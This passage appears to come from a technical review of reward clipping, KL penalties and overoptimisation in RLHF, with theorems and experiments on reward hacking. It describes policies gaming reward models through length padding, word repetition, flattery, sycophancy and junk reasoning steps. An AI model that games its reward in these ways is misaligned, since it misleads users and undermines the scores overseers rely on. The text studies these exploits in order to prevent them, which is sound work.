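Without a cap, the damage also depends on how often the reward model makes extreme errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, analyse this by splitting the proxy reward $U$ into the true value $V$ and an error $X$, so that $U = V + X$. A distribution is heavy-tailed if, for every $t > 0$,

$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,P(U > x) = \infty$$

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. Power-law and lognormal distributions are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

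Their Theorem 1 says that a small KL divergence puts no limit on the mean of a heavy-tailed distribution. For any heavy-tailed distribution $Q$ and any positive $M$ and $\varepsilon$, there is a distribution $P$ with

$$\mathbb{E}_P[U] > M \quad\text{and}\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) < \varepsilon$$

The proof constructs a policy by raising the probability of scoring above a threshold $t$ to $k/t$. Since each of these outcomes scores more than $t$, together they add at least about $k$ to the mean. The divergence is at most roughly $(k/t)\log\big(1/P_Q(U>t)\big)$. Under a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence goes to zero as $t$ rises.

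For example, suppose the chance of a score above $x$ is $x^{-3}$, and let $k = 10$. With a threshold of 1,000, the new policy scores above the threshold 1% of the time, up from one in a billion. The mean rises by about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.15. With a threshold of one million, the mean rises by the same amount, but the KL divergence is only 0.0003. With an exponential tail, $e^{-x}$, the same construction raises the mean by 10, with a KL divergence of about 10 at either threshold.

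If $Q$ is light-tailed, a limit on the KL divergence also limits the mean of $P$, which approaches the mean of $Q$ as the divergence goes to zero (Theorem 2). Theorem 3 extends the heavy-tail result to language models. A model generates text by appending tokens, and the reward depends only on the finished text, so any reweighting of finished responses corresponds to some next-token policy. If the base policy's rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, some policy therefore has an expected reward above $M$ and a KL divergence below $\varepsilon$.

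If the true value is light-tailed but the errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed, there are policies whose proxy reward grows without limit while their drift goes to zero. By Theorem 2, their true value ends up no higher than the base policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Increasing $\beta$ doesn't help, because the penalty goes to zero whatever the value of $\beta$.

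The theorems show that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. According to the paper, the outcome depends on how training unfolds, and it is more likely that reward and drift both grow, which could still produce good answers.

The team did produce the failure with PPO by building a heavy-tailed error into the reward. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on a reward model's score plus a term based on how many times the word "the" appeared. They adjusted the KL penalty during training to aim for a fixed amount of drift, and they did not clip the rewards. The proxy reward passed one billion, and the responses filled with "the".

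### Why a bounded reward removes this failure

A cap cuts off the upper tail of the proxy reward, so Theorem 1 no longer applies. If a policy replaces a share $p$ of its responses with exploits, its mean clipped reward can rise by at most $2cp$. With $c = 5$ and one exploit in 100,000 responses, the rise is at most 0.0001, compared with about 15 in the power-law example. The policy now has to produce an exploit often to gain much from it, which increases the KL penalty.

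A cap also helps when engineers hold drift at a target instead of fixing $\beta$. Kwa and colleagues describe a policy that can change the quality of its answers, how often it exploits the reward and how extreme those exploits are. At a fixed level of drift, the policy can raise the proxy reward by making its exploits more extreme. Once an exploit reaches the cap, making it more extreme earns no additional reward.

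The paper states that clipping would have prevented its PPO result, though the team did not test this. A cap would have stopped the reward from reaching a billion, but a response that repeated "the" just enough times to reach the cap would still have tied with the best honest answers.

The limit has to apply to each response. Kwa and colleagues warn against bounding the average instead, as in the objective

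$$\sigma\big(\mathbb{E}[U]\big) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})$$

where $\sigma$ is a bounded function such as a sigmoid. Suppose that one response in a million is an exploit scoring one billion. It adds 1,000 to the average, which takes the sigmoid to its maximum. Under heavy-tailed errors the policy can get there with almost no drift, so every near-optimal policy stays close to the base policy and gains almost no true value. If each score has its own cap of 5, the same exploit adds at most 0.00001 to the average.

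Clipping each reward can be a mistake when extreme values reflect real outcomes. The paper's example is an agent that trades shares, where returns are heavy-tailed. With a clipped reward, the agent would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### How high the cap should be

Heavy tails are not the only concern, because a policy can also lose true value to errors of moderate size. Theorem 4 gives a favourable case. If $V$ and $X$ are light-tailed and independent, and $V$ has no upper limit, then

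$$\lim_{\beta\to 0^+} \mathbb{E}\big[V(\pi^*_\beta)\big] = \infty$$

The exponential formula suggests why. Since $e^{(V+X)/\beta} = e^{V/\beta}\,e^{X/\beta}$, the optimal policy favours high true value and high error separately, and independence keeps one from crowding out the other. (This needs tails that fall faster than an exponential. Otherwise $Z$ becomes infinite once $\beta$ is small enough.)

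Theorems 5 and 6 replace the KL penalty with a simpler kind of optimisation, which keeps only responses whose proxy reward is at least $t$. The resulting policy is also the optimal one under a one-sided cap of $t$ as $\beta$ goes to zero. The two theorems therefore describe what happens as an engineer raises the cap, though the paper does not make this connection.

Both theorems assume that error and true value are independent. In Theorem 5 the error has a heavy tail (slightly heavier than the definition above requires) and the true value has a much lighter one. The result is

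$$\lim_{t\to\infty} \mathbb{E}[V \mid X+V \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[V]$$

A high enough cap therefore leaves the policy no better than the base policy. In Theorem 6, by contrast, the error $X$ has a very light tail, with $P(X > t+1)/P(X > t)$ going to zero, and the true value $V$ has a finite mean but no upper limit. The conditional mean of $V$ then goes to infinity, so raising the cap keeps helping.

The next table shows the effect of moderate caps, based on an original calculation. The true value follows a standard normal distribution, and 0.1% of responses receive an error of 100 points regardless of their true value. This error is bounded, so it isn't strictly heavy-tailed, but it has a similar effect when the cap is far below 100. The figures are for the limit as the KL penalty approaches zero.

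| Cap | Share of exploits | Mean true value | Mean true value without errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 1.52 | 1.53 |
| 2 | 4.2% | 2.27 | 2.37 |
| 2.5 | 13.9% | 2.43 | 2.82 |
| 3 | 42.6% | 1.89 | 3.28 |
| 4 | 96.9% | 0.13 | 4.23 |

Raising the cap helps until honest answers good enough to reach it are about as rare as exploits. The mean true value peaks at a cap of about 2.5 and falls almost to the base policy's value of 0 at a cap of 4. The best cap depends on how often the base policy produces each kind of response, and engineers can't determine those frequencies from the scores alone.

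Kwa and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall with best-of-$n$ sampling on artificial data, using up to 65,536 samples. With normally distributed errors, the true value rose throughout. With heavy-tailed lognormal or Student's t errors, it eventually declined, in most cases after 100 to 1,000 samples. With errors from the extremely heavy-tailed Lévy distribution, it never rose much above zero.

Independence is the weakest assumption here. The paper says that real reward models seem to violate it, and gives an example where the true value stops rising even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true value. The true value is standard normal. Responses with a true value between −1 and 1 receive normal errors with a variance of 4, and all others are scored exactly. Almost every response that scores above a high threshold is a mediocre one with a large error. The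 paper gives 0 as the limit of the mean true value as the threshold rises. For normal errors the limit should be 1, because responses with a true value near 1 need the smallest error to pass the threshold, but the mean still stops rising.

The team uses this kind of dependence to explain why Gao and colleagues observed overoptimisation even though reward models look light-tailed. Responses with large reward errors may also have features that make them worse, which we would not expect if the errors were independent of response quality.

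### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

The available tests mostly suggest that reward-model scores are not heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were roughly normal, and so were the Pythia model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

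Random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so the team also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The highest-scoring sequence they found scored 2.24, and the chat model's probability of writing it was about $e^{-1340}$. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the chat model and would raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The search therefore found no sequence that gave an extreme reward for a small KL divergence, but it covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences.

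(Strictly speaking, no reward model with a limited input length can be heavy-tailed, because it has finitely many inputs and therefore a highest score. The paper applies the term to models whose scores get large enough and follow a heavy-tailed pattern within their range.)

A reward distribution that is light-tailed before training can also develop a heavier tail as the policy learns to exploit the reward model. Zhang and colleagues agree that open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts. They trained a policy to attack an 8-billion-parameter reward model by passing it raw token numbers without the prompt, which allowed nonsensical text to score highly. Under a KL penalty, the upper tail became heavier than normal. The attacked model's score kept rising, while a separate reward model's score rose and then fell. Because this was a deliberate attack, it is weak evidence of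 how often the same thing happens in ordinary training.

### Combining a cap with a stronger penalty

A slightly misplaced cap can fail badly partly because the KL-optimal policy depends exponentially on the reward. Zhang and colleagues study penalties based on Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in a response's probability more heavily than KL does. They prove that limiting this divergence also limits the gain in reward, even for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. In their experiments with artificially stretched scores, a stronger reward model's ratings rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty, but mostly rose and levelled off under the Rényi penalties.

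Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, combine clipped scores with a related penalty. Their method selects among sampled responses after a safety filter has removed some of them, and doesn't train the policy. They measure how far selection concentrates on particular responses with

$$C = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y\mid x)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

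where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the distribution of responses that pass the filter. Choosing only from the top 1% of that distribution, for example, gives $C = 100$. The method clips the scores to a range of width $R$ and subtracts $\frac{\beta}{2}(C-1)$, which guarantees that $C \le 1 + R/\beta$. With a KL penalty, the corresponding guarantee from the exponential formula is only $C \le e^{R/\beta}$. For $R = 10$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the two limits are 101 and about $3\times10^{43}$, although the same $\beta$ does not mean the same strength of penalty in both.

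A limit on $C$ restricts how much selection can amplify a rare failure. If a share $\kappa$ of the filtered responses is unsafe, selection can change that share by at most $\sqrt{(C-1)\,\kappa(1-\kappa)}$. With $C = 101$, a one-in-a-million failure can rise to at most about 1%. If 1% of the filtered responses are unsafe before selection, this bound is too loose to help.

The new penalty also reduces the harm from a badly placed cap. In the earlier example with scores of 6 and 20, the optimal policy under a cap of 10 and $\beta = 0.1$ produced almost entirely exploits. Replacing the KL penalty with the new one, at the same $\beta$, gives about 9% exploits and 91% good honest answers.

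In Wachi and colleagues' language-model tests, the benefit of clipping depended on the reward model. They sampled 256 responses to each of 714 adversarial prompts. With one reward model, when they picked the highest-scoring response that passed the filter, the rate of unsafe selections rose from 9.1% with 1 sample to 13.4% with 256, while the clipped method stayed closer to the rate for random selection. With another reward model, picking the highest score gave a rate of 6.8% at 256 samples, compared with 8.7% for the clipped method. Clipping ignores some of the differences between scores, which makes the result worse when the highest-scoring responses really are safer.

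### From the optimum to actual training

All these formulas describe an optimal policy, but training may stop well short of it, which sometimes helps prevent exploitation. A policy that generates a million responses during training will probably never produce an exploit that has a one-in-a-trillion chance per response, so training can't reinforce it. This protection disappears if milder versions of the exploit also score well, because training can then approach it in steps.

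Training can also miss the optimum in a harmful way. The conditioning limit requires the policy to keep all saturated responses in the same relative proportions as under the base policy, and Dymetman argues that language models may be unable to represent such a distribution. Concentrating on a few high-reward responses is much easier, and a small $\beta$ weights reward far more heavily than closeness to the base policy.

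In a small example from the paper, the policy generates three tokens from a vocabulary of three, choosing each token based only on the previous one. It receives a reward of 1 when the first and last tokens match, which happens in nine sequences. At $\beta = 0.2$, the three sequences that repeat a single token get 97% of the probability. At $\beta = 0.1$, just one sequence gets 97%. The six rewarded sequences that contain two different tokens would get about 49% of the probability in the conditioning limit, but the policy rarely produces them.

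A cap creates the same kind of tie between saturated responses. If the formula predicts 5% exploits on a prompt, a policy that collapses in this way could instead produce almost no exploits, or almost only exploits. Models settle on repetitive text especially easily, so a reward model that overrates repetition might make collapse onto exploits more likely. Dymetman's example contains no exploits, so it doesn't test this.

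## Experiments with clipped rewards in RLHF

Whether a cap is safe depends on how honest answers and exploits score. Engineers don't know this when a training run starts, so they have to find a workable limit by trial and error. Zheng and colleagues (2023) and *ODIN* (2024) reported such trials with 7-billion-parameter models derived from the first two Llama generations. These studies are now dated, but their ablations are still informative. In more recent experiments by Fu and colleagues, mostly with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, one kind of clipping failed completely.

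### The running clip in PPO-max

Zheng and colleagues wanted a version of PPO that would stay stable over long runs. Their policy started as a Chinese-language model fine-tuned on a million instructions. The reward model was trained on 30,000 pairs of responses compared by hired annotators.

Under plain PPO, the loss curves converged and the reward climbed, but neither people nor GPT-4 judged the answers better. The team calls this "pattern collapse" because the policy keeps returning to a few patterns that the reward model scores too highly. The policy's responses became longer and more predictable, and it drifted away from the base policy. The distribution of reward scores was stable before the collapse but had a long tail afterwards.

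The team then tested ways of restraining the reward, tracking response length, predictability and KL divergence as warning signs. Dividing rewards by a running standard deviation, without clipping, made little difference. Normalising rewards and then clipping them steadied training, but with the narrow range of $\delta = 0.3$ the effect was temporary. The warning signs kept rising, and the team concluded that the policy would still collapse if training continued.

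Looser clipping limits let the policy change more and reach higher rewards later in training, but higher rewards did not mean better answers in human evaluation. The limit is hard to tune because the reward curve doesn't show which setting is best, and human evaluation is too expensive to repeat for every candidate. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend a relaxed clip combined with other constraints on the policy.

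The KL penalty was the main constraint in these experiments. With a weight of 0.05, it corrected the late drift that clipping alone had allowed. A bonus for varied output could also keep training stable, but it had its own threshold, and changing that threshold by 10% was enough to make a run fail.

The final recipe, PPO-max, normalises and clips rewards using their running mean and variance, then adds the KL penalty. It also trains the critic before the policy starts learning, limits the gradient norm and the critic's loss, reuses few old responses and mixes in some ordinary language-model training. Training remained stable for 10,000 steps.

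Human evaluators preferred the resulting English model on 62% of harmlessness prompts and its starting point on 5%. On helpfulness prompts, the figures were 44% and 30%. These results are for the whole recipe, so they don't show how much the clip contributed. The ablation isolates the clip, but it measures stability rather than answer quality.

### Fixed caps and longer answers

*ODIN* studies writing longer answers, an exploit that is easy to measure. The team trained a reward model on 22,065 examples from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that people wrote and ranked. The reward model picked the preferred answer in 86.8% of test pairs where that answer was longer, but in only 39.3% where it was shorter, which is worse than guessing.

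The reward model picked the preferred answer in 70.1% of the test pairs. Always picking the longer answer would have been right in 66% of them.

The team then trained Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, against this reward on 7,494 prompts. In the PPO runs they varied the clipping ($c = 2$, $c = 4$ or none), learning rate, KL weight, policy-ratio limit and batch size. The full grid has 324 combinations, but they did not finish the runs with the smallest KL weight. They also tested ReMax, a simpler algorithm without a critic. Its baseline is the score of the answer the policy gives when it always picks the most probable next token.

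GPT-4 compared each trained model's answers with Vicuna's on 300 prompts, seeing every pair in both orders. The team turned the verdicts into a win score:

$$\text{win score} = 50 + 100 \times \frac{\text{wins} - \text{losses}}{\text{number of prompts}}$$

A model that wins as often as it loses gets a win score of 50. GPT-4 tends to favour long answers, so a higher score could just reflect length. To account for this, the team plotted win scores against average length and compared the best score each method reached at a given length.

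With a suitable cap, PPO reached higher win scores with answers close in length to the starting model's, which averaged about 220 tokens. Clipping could also improve ReMax, but a cap of $c = 1$ hindered learning because better answers that scored above 1 earned no extra reward.

Reward clipping also made other settings harder to choose. Without it, a tighter policy-ratio limit improved the best win scores by about 2.5 points, but with it, limits of 0.1 and 0.4 both did better than 0.2. There is no obvious reason for the middle value to be worst, so this may be noise. The team found no simple rule for tuning these settings together. Their comparison uses the best results from many runs, so an engineer who can do only one or two runs should expect a smaller benefit from clipping.

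Changing the reward model worked better than clipping its output. The team trained a reward model with two outputs, one that absorbed the effect of length and one that had as little correlation with length as possible, and used only the second to train the policy. The rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to about 0.01, while overall accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. (The new reward was still right only 45.4% of the time when the preferred answer was shorter.)

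At average lengths of 210 tokens or more, policies trained on this reward had higher win scores than the PPO and ReMax baselines, even though the baselines had reward clipping, length penalties and a larger tuning budget. In a separate comparison at similar lengths, eight college students also preferred the new policies to ones trained on the ordinary reward with a length penalty.

### Fixed and running limits on a newer model

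Fu and colleagues tested both kinds of limit on Gemma2-2B. They used about 33,000 examples from UltraFeedback, a dataset of compared responses, to train the base policy, the reward model and then the PPO policy. The reward model chose the preferred response in about 70% of test pairs, an accuracy similar to that of the reward model in the *ODIN* experiments. The standard KL weight was 0.005. During training, they used DeepSeek-V3, another language model, to judge how often the policy's answers beat those of the base policy.

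PPO without reward clipping overoptimised badly. When prompted for slides on the use of microchips in aerospace, the policy produced a string of grand technical words that made no sense. In a related experiment, a user asked for a comparison of the prices of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas. The policy described Caribbean beaches and resorts at length and never mentioned prices.

The team tested upper limits on the reward, including the one-sided cap of 5, in runs of two passes through the data. Lower caps reduced the proxy reward and improved the win rate. Raising the KL weight from 0.01 to 0.1 had a similar effect. The cap results are the most direct evidence that a fixed cap can reduce overoptimisation in RLHF, but they come from training curves. The paper's benchmark comparison does not include a fixed cap.

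The comparison includes the running clip. DeepSeek-V3 judged the models after one pass through the data, using AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. AlpacaEval measures how often a model's answers beat the base policy's, and MT-Bench scores two-turn conversations out of 10.

| Model | AlpacaEval win rate | Average answer length | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 50% | 899 | 4.56 |
| Unclipped PPO | 0.37% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
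| Running normalisation, no clip | 0.12% | 3,183 | 1.51 |
| Running clip | 0% | 3,096 | 1.26 |

The running clip did not prevent the collapse, and PPO scored slightly worse with it than without reward clipping. This difference means little, because both policies had stopped giving useful answers and the table has only one result per method. The collapse itself is much too large to dismiss as noise.

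Training with the length-independent reward from *ODIN* also collapsed here, with a win rate of 0%, an MT-Bench score of 1.36 and the longest answers of any method, at 3,672. The reward's success with Vicuna did not carry over to this setup, so a cap that works on one model may also fail on another.

The paper's results also suggest placing the cap about 1.4 points above the base policy's typical score on the same prompt. The scores imply a probability that the policy's answer is better than the base policy's, and this probability matched the judge's verdicts reasonably well up to about 80%, but less well beyond that. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 80% corresponds to a lead of about 1.4 points. A single cap of 5 for all prompts can't maintain this margin, because the reward model's zero point varies between prompts.

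In later experiments, the team trained four models on a different preference dataset. Unclipped PPO eventually overoptimised or collapsed with Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B, but stayed stable with Qwen3-4B-Base. Gemma2-9B's win rate fell to zero, so using a larger model did not prevent collapse. Training was usually steadier with GRPO, though Llama3.1-8B's win rate still dropped from about 68% to 52%.

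Some models evidently need a limit on the reward much more than others. But these experiments tested only a smooth, sigmoid-shaped limit against unclipped rewards, so they don't replicate the results for the fixed cap or the running clip.

### Why the running clip may have failed

The running clip's upper limit probably rose with the policy's scores, as in the earlier example with exploits, so the clip set no fixed limit on the reward over the whole run. This is an inference from how the clip works, and Fu and colleagues did not test it directly.

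Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 2 and their average rises as the policy learns to exploit the reward model. The table shows how much more reward a response scoring 2 points above the average gets than an average response.

| Average score | Upper limit of running clip | Extra reward under running clip | Extra reward under fixed cap of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
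| 10 | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| 20 | 22 | 2 | 0 |

The fixed cap removes the incentive to score higher once most responses reach it, whereas the running clip leaves that incentive as strong at an average score of 20 as it was at 0. The running clip limits how much any single response can gain over the current average, but many small gains can still add up to a very high score.

The result also depends on how the code computes the running mean. If it averages over the whole run, the limit lags behind the policy's current scores. For example, if scores rise steadily from 0 to 10, the overall mean is 5, the standard deviation is about 2.9 and the upper limit is 7.9. Most new responses then score above the limit and get the same clipped reward, which removes the incentive to score higher. But if scores stay at 10 for as long again, the limit rises to about 10.7 and scores can rise again. A clip based on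 such a slow-moving mean therefore delays overoptimisation but does not cap scores permanently.

Two other results fit this explanation. Training also collapsed with running normalisation and no clip, which likewise measures each score against a moving average. In the PPO-max ablation, the clip at $\delta = 0.3$ kept training stable only for a time, as expected if the limit moves.

Running min-max scaling, which places each score between the lowest and highest so far, also has moving limits, yet its win rate on AlpacaEval was 71%. Moving limits are therefore not enough to cause a collapse. The difference may be that min-max scaling, unlike the running clip, weakens the incentive as the range of scores grows. If the range widens from 8 points to 28, a 2-point improvement raises the scaled reward by 0.07 instead of 0.25.

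The running clip may also have weakened the penalty for long answers. Fu and colleagues' algorithm subtracts a penalty for excessive length before it clips the reward. Suppose the clipping range is 3 to 7 and a long answer scores 6. A penalty of 3 reduces its reward to 3, but so does a penalty of 10, because the clip raises any lower value to 3. Past that point, the policy can write more without reducing its reward further. A one-sided cap such as $\min(r, 5)$ has no lower limit, so it avoids this problem.

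But losing the length penalty can't be the whole explanation, because training with running normalisation and no clip kept the penalty and still produced slightly longer answers. A direct test would be to train the same model twice, once with a running clip and once with the clip fixed at its initial limits, leaving everything else unchanged.

### Why PPO-max remained stable

PPO-max trained stably for 10,000 steps even though it also uses a running clip. This doesn't necessarily contradict the explanation above, because the two setups differ in several ways that could affect stability.

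| | PPO-max | Fu and colleagues' running clip |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 7-billion-parameter Llama descendant | Gemma2-2B |
| Clipping range | ±δ standard deviations, with a loose δ recommended | ±1 standard deviation |
| Units after clipping | Standard deviations, centred on zero | The reward model's own units |
| KL weight | 0.05 in the main KL test | 0.005 |
| Critic | Trained before the policy starts learning | Starts as a copy of the reward model and learns alongside the policy |
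| Language-model training during PPO | Yes | Not part of the listed algorithm |

The KL penalty is probably the most important difference. If PPO-max uses $\delta = 1$, its clipped rewards cover a range of 2. At a KL weight of 0.05, moving from the bottom of that range to the top is worth a KL divergence of up to 40. If the standard deviation of Fu and colleagues' rewards is 1, their range is also 2, but at a weight of 0.005 the same move is worth a divergence of up to 400. The policy can afford to drift ten times as far for the same gain in reward. (The values of 1 are assumptions made for the comparison.)

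The gap can widen during training. If the standard deviation of the scores doubles, so does the range in Fu and colleagues' version, while the KL weight stays the same. PPO-max measures rewards in standard deviations, so its range doesn't change.

Centring the rewards on zero may also help the critic, because its targets then don't rise with the policy's scores. Pre-training the critic should make the first updates more reliable.

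PPO-max succeeded, but Zheng and colleagues' ablation suggests that the KL penalty supplied most of its long-term stability and that a running clip can't prevent overoptimisation by itself. Nobody varied the other differences between the two setups one at a time, so the experiments don't establish which of them mattered.

### Does a cap make the KL penalty unnecessary?

*ODIN* reports that, without reward clipping, a larger KL weight limited the growth in answer length but also kept the policy close to the starting model and lowered the win score. With clipping, changing the KL weight made little difference, especially when answers were about as long as the starting model's.

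*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey, concludes that strong optimisation can overwhelm a reshaped reward, and that limiting how far the policy moves does not correct an unreliable reward. It therefore argues that reliable protection requires limits on both the reward and the policy's movement.

These positions conflict less than they appear to. *ODIN* varied the KL weight between 0.0025 and 0.02 but never set it to zero in the PPO runs. Its results therefore show that the exact weight mattered little within that range, but they don't show that the policy could do without the penalty. Answers close to the starting length may also come mostly from policies that had not drifted far, in which case a stronger penalty would have had little to correct.

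The formula for the optimal policy gives a possible explanation for this result. At $\beta = 0.02$, a response one point below the cap has only about $2 \times 10^{-22}$ times the weight of one at the cap, so lowering $\beta$ further has almost no effect unless responses at the cap are extraordinarily rare. Without a cap, the policy can still gain reward by favouring higher-scoring responses, and the KL weight $\beta$ helps determine how far it goes. This explanation has not been demonstrated, since the runs lasted only 702 updates and may have stopped well short of the optimum.

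The other experiments better support the survey's view. PPO-max needed a KL penalty to stay stable after clipping alone began to fail. Fu and colleagues' win rate improved when they raised the KL weight to 0.1, five times the highest value in the *ODIN* sweep. An engineer who adds a cap may be able to spend less time tuning the KL weight, but these results give no good reason to remove the penalty.

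## Exploits that clipping does not stop

Clipping removes only the part of a reward above the cap. A policy can still gain reward from an exploit that slightly raises scores that stay below the cap, collects a capped reward many times, earns the same maximum as a legitimate answer, or reaches the cap on prompts where no legitimate answer does.

### Small gains below the cap

Suppose the cap is 5 and a plain answer scores 2.0. Padding it with an extra paragraph raises the score to 2.3, because the reward model scores longer answers slightly higher. Both scores are below the cap, so clipping does not change the 0.3-point bonus. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of padding by $e^3$, or about 20. If the base policy pads 10% of its answers, the optimal policy pads 69%.

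GRPO can turn even a tiny bonus into a strong training signal because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If three plain answers each score 2.0 and a padded answer scores slightly higher, the padded answer gets an advantage of +1.73, which is the maximum for a group of four and the same as it would get with a score of 12. Only a cap at or below 2.0 would remove the bonus, and that would also hide every real difference in quality above 2.0.

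In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of PPO's improvement can come from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three tasks. On WebGPT, whose questions call for long answers, the average reward rose only from −0.45 to 0.25, while the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens. A cap meant to catch extreme scores would do little to prevent such a small rise in reward.

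To separate the effect of length from other changes, the team sorted answers into 20-token bands and compared rewards before and after training within each band. Only 2% of the reward gain remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on a dialogue task and 53% on technical questions, where the starting answers were already close to the length limit.

The team also replaced the reward model with a formula that measures nothing but length:

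$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

Here $L$ is a target length. This reward can never exceed 1, yet on WebGPT the policy trained on it beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for ordinary PPO. Language models judged these comparisons and may favour long answers, but that can't fully explain the result, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty moved the policy away from repetition and towards more descriptive text.

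The study tested rewards normalised by a running mean and standard deviation, but did not test a cap. Normalisation cut the average WebGPT answer to 128 tokens, though answers on all three tasks were still longer than before training.

Training still lengthens answers with newer models and algorithms. In Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, GRPO lengthened the average answer of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model by 36% and that of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by 17%. Both models also won more comparisons after a correction for length, so some of the extra text may have been useful.

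Length is one of several features that earn such bonuses. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used a language model to write pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Reward models and language-model judges preferred the answer with more of the feature in over 60% of cases, and their choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models' choices differed from people's more than half the time. The gap was smallest for lists (around 15%), which people also liked.

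The study counted how often the score rose, not how much it rose, and did not train policies on these scores. But training can amplify even a small rise if it is consistent.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the size of this effect for sycophancy, which they define as agreement with a user's false belief. Suppose the base policy agrees with probability $p$, and agreeing answers earn $\Delta$ more reward on average than corrections. When optimisation is weak (a large $\beta$), training changes the probability of agreement by about

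$$\frac{p(1-p)\,\Delta}{\beta}$$

The formula depends only on average rewards, so sycophancy can grow without any extreme scores. With $p = 0.2$, $\beta = 0.1$ and a gap of 0.02 points, agreement rises by about 3 percentage points.

Clipping replaces $\Delta$ with the gap between the average clipped rewards, which can be worse. Suppose agreeing answers always score 2, while 80% of corrections score 1 and the best 20% score 8. Corrections average 2.4, so weak optimisation favours them. A cap of 4 lowers their average to 1.6, and weak optimisation now favours agreement. (Stronger optimisation favours corrections again, because the best ones still have the highest clipped reward.)

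Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward instead. Unlike a cap, this kind of penalty works at any score, but engineers have to know which feature to penalise.

### Capped rewards that add up

A cap $c$ on the reward at each step does not limit the total reward if the policy controls the number of steps. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites a boat-racing agent that spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the course. If each power-up gives a reward of 1, collecting a hundred gives 100. Discounting future rewards limits the total to $c/(1-\gamma)$, but with $\gamma = 0.99$ that is still 100 times the cap. With $\gamma = 1$, a common choice in RLHF, only the maximum length of the episode limits the total.

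The same problem occurs in language model training when a process reward model scores every step of a solution. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained such a model to predict whether the reasoning so far was correct. Its scores lie between 0 and 1, so the reward it gave each step was already capped. The researchers added these scores to a reward for the correct final answer and used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems.

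The policy learned to write long strings of short steps, some of them a single word or an emoji. In one solution, the useful steps scored between 0.93 and 0.98, and a step containing only the word "nothing" scored 0.13. The low score was reasonable, but it was still positive, so every such step added to the solution's return, which reached 146.42.

A lower cap does not solve this. The table compares three hypothetical solutions that start with the same five good steps, which score 0.95 each. One stops there, another adds 50 more steps that also score 0.95 each, and the last adds 50 junk steps that score 0.13 each.

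| Solution | Total, no extra cap | Total, cap of 0.5 per step | Total, Gao and colleagues' clip at η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five good steps | 4.75 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Plus 50 repeated good steps | 52.25 | 27.5 | 0 |
| Plus 50 junk steps | 11.25 | 9.0 | −18.5 |

The last column uses the clip that Gao and colleagues designed for this problem. For a step with score $r_k$ and a threshold $\eta$, the reward is

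$$\min(r_k - \eta,\ 0) = \min(r_k, \eta) - \eta$$

The right-hand side caps each step's reward at $\eta$, then subtracts $\eta$ from it. The subtraction removes the benefit of adding extra steps. Subtracting a constant from a whole response's score has no effect, but subtracting $\eta$ from every step lowers the total for a $K$-step solution by $K\eta$, which penalises length.

The upper limit on each step's reward has to be zero, so that good steps don't change the total reward and bad steps lower it. If the limit is positive, the policy can increase its total reward by adding harmless steps. If the limit is negative, even good steps lower the total, so the policy can increase it by skipping reasoning that it needs.

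Repeating a good step also leaves the return unchanged under this clip, which removes the reward for repetition without necessarily penalising it. In Gao and colleagues' tests on artificially padded solutions, the clipped return fell as the repetition grew, which suggests that some repeated steps scored below the threshold. A fixed penalty per step was less reliable and could still favour the padded solutions. For example, if the penalty is 0.1, a junk step that scores 0.13 still adds 0.03 to the return.

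Their other method, Delta, pays each step the difference between its own score and the next step's. The final step gets no process reward, and the one before it keeps its full score. The total is then

$$(r_1 - r_2) + (r_2 - r_3) + \dots + (r_{K-2} - r_{K-1}) + r_{K-1} = r_1$$

All the later scores cancel, so the total cannot exceed 1 however many steps the policy writes.

The next table gives accuracy on the MATH benchmark. Greedy accuracy is the accuracy of answers built by taking the most probable token at each step, and sampled accuracy is that of answers drawn at random from the policy.

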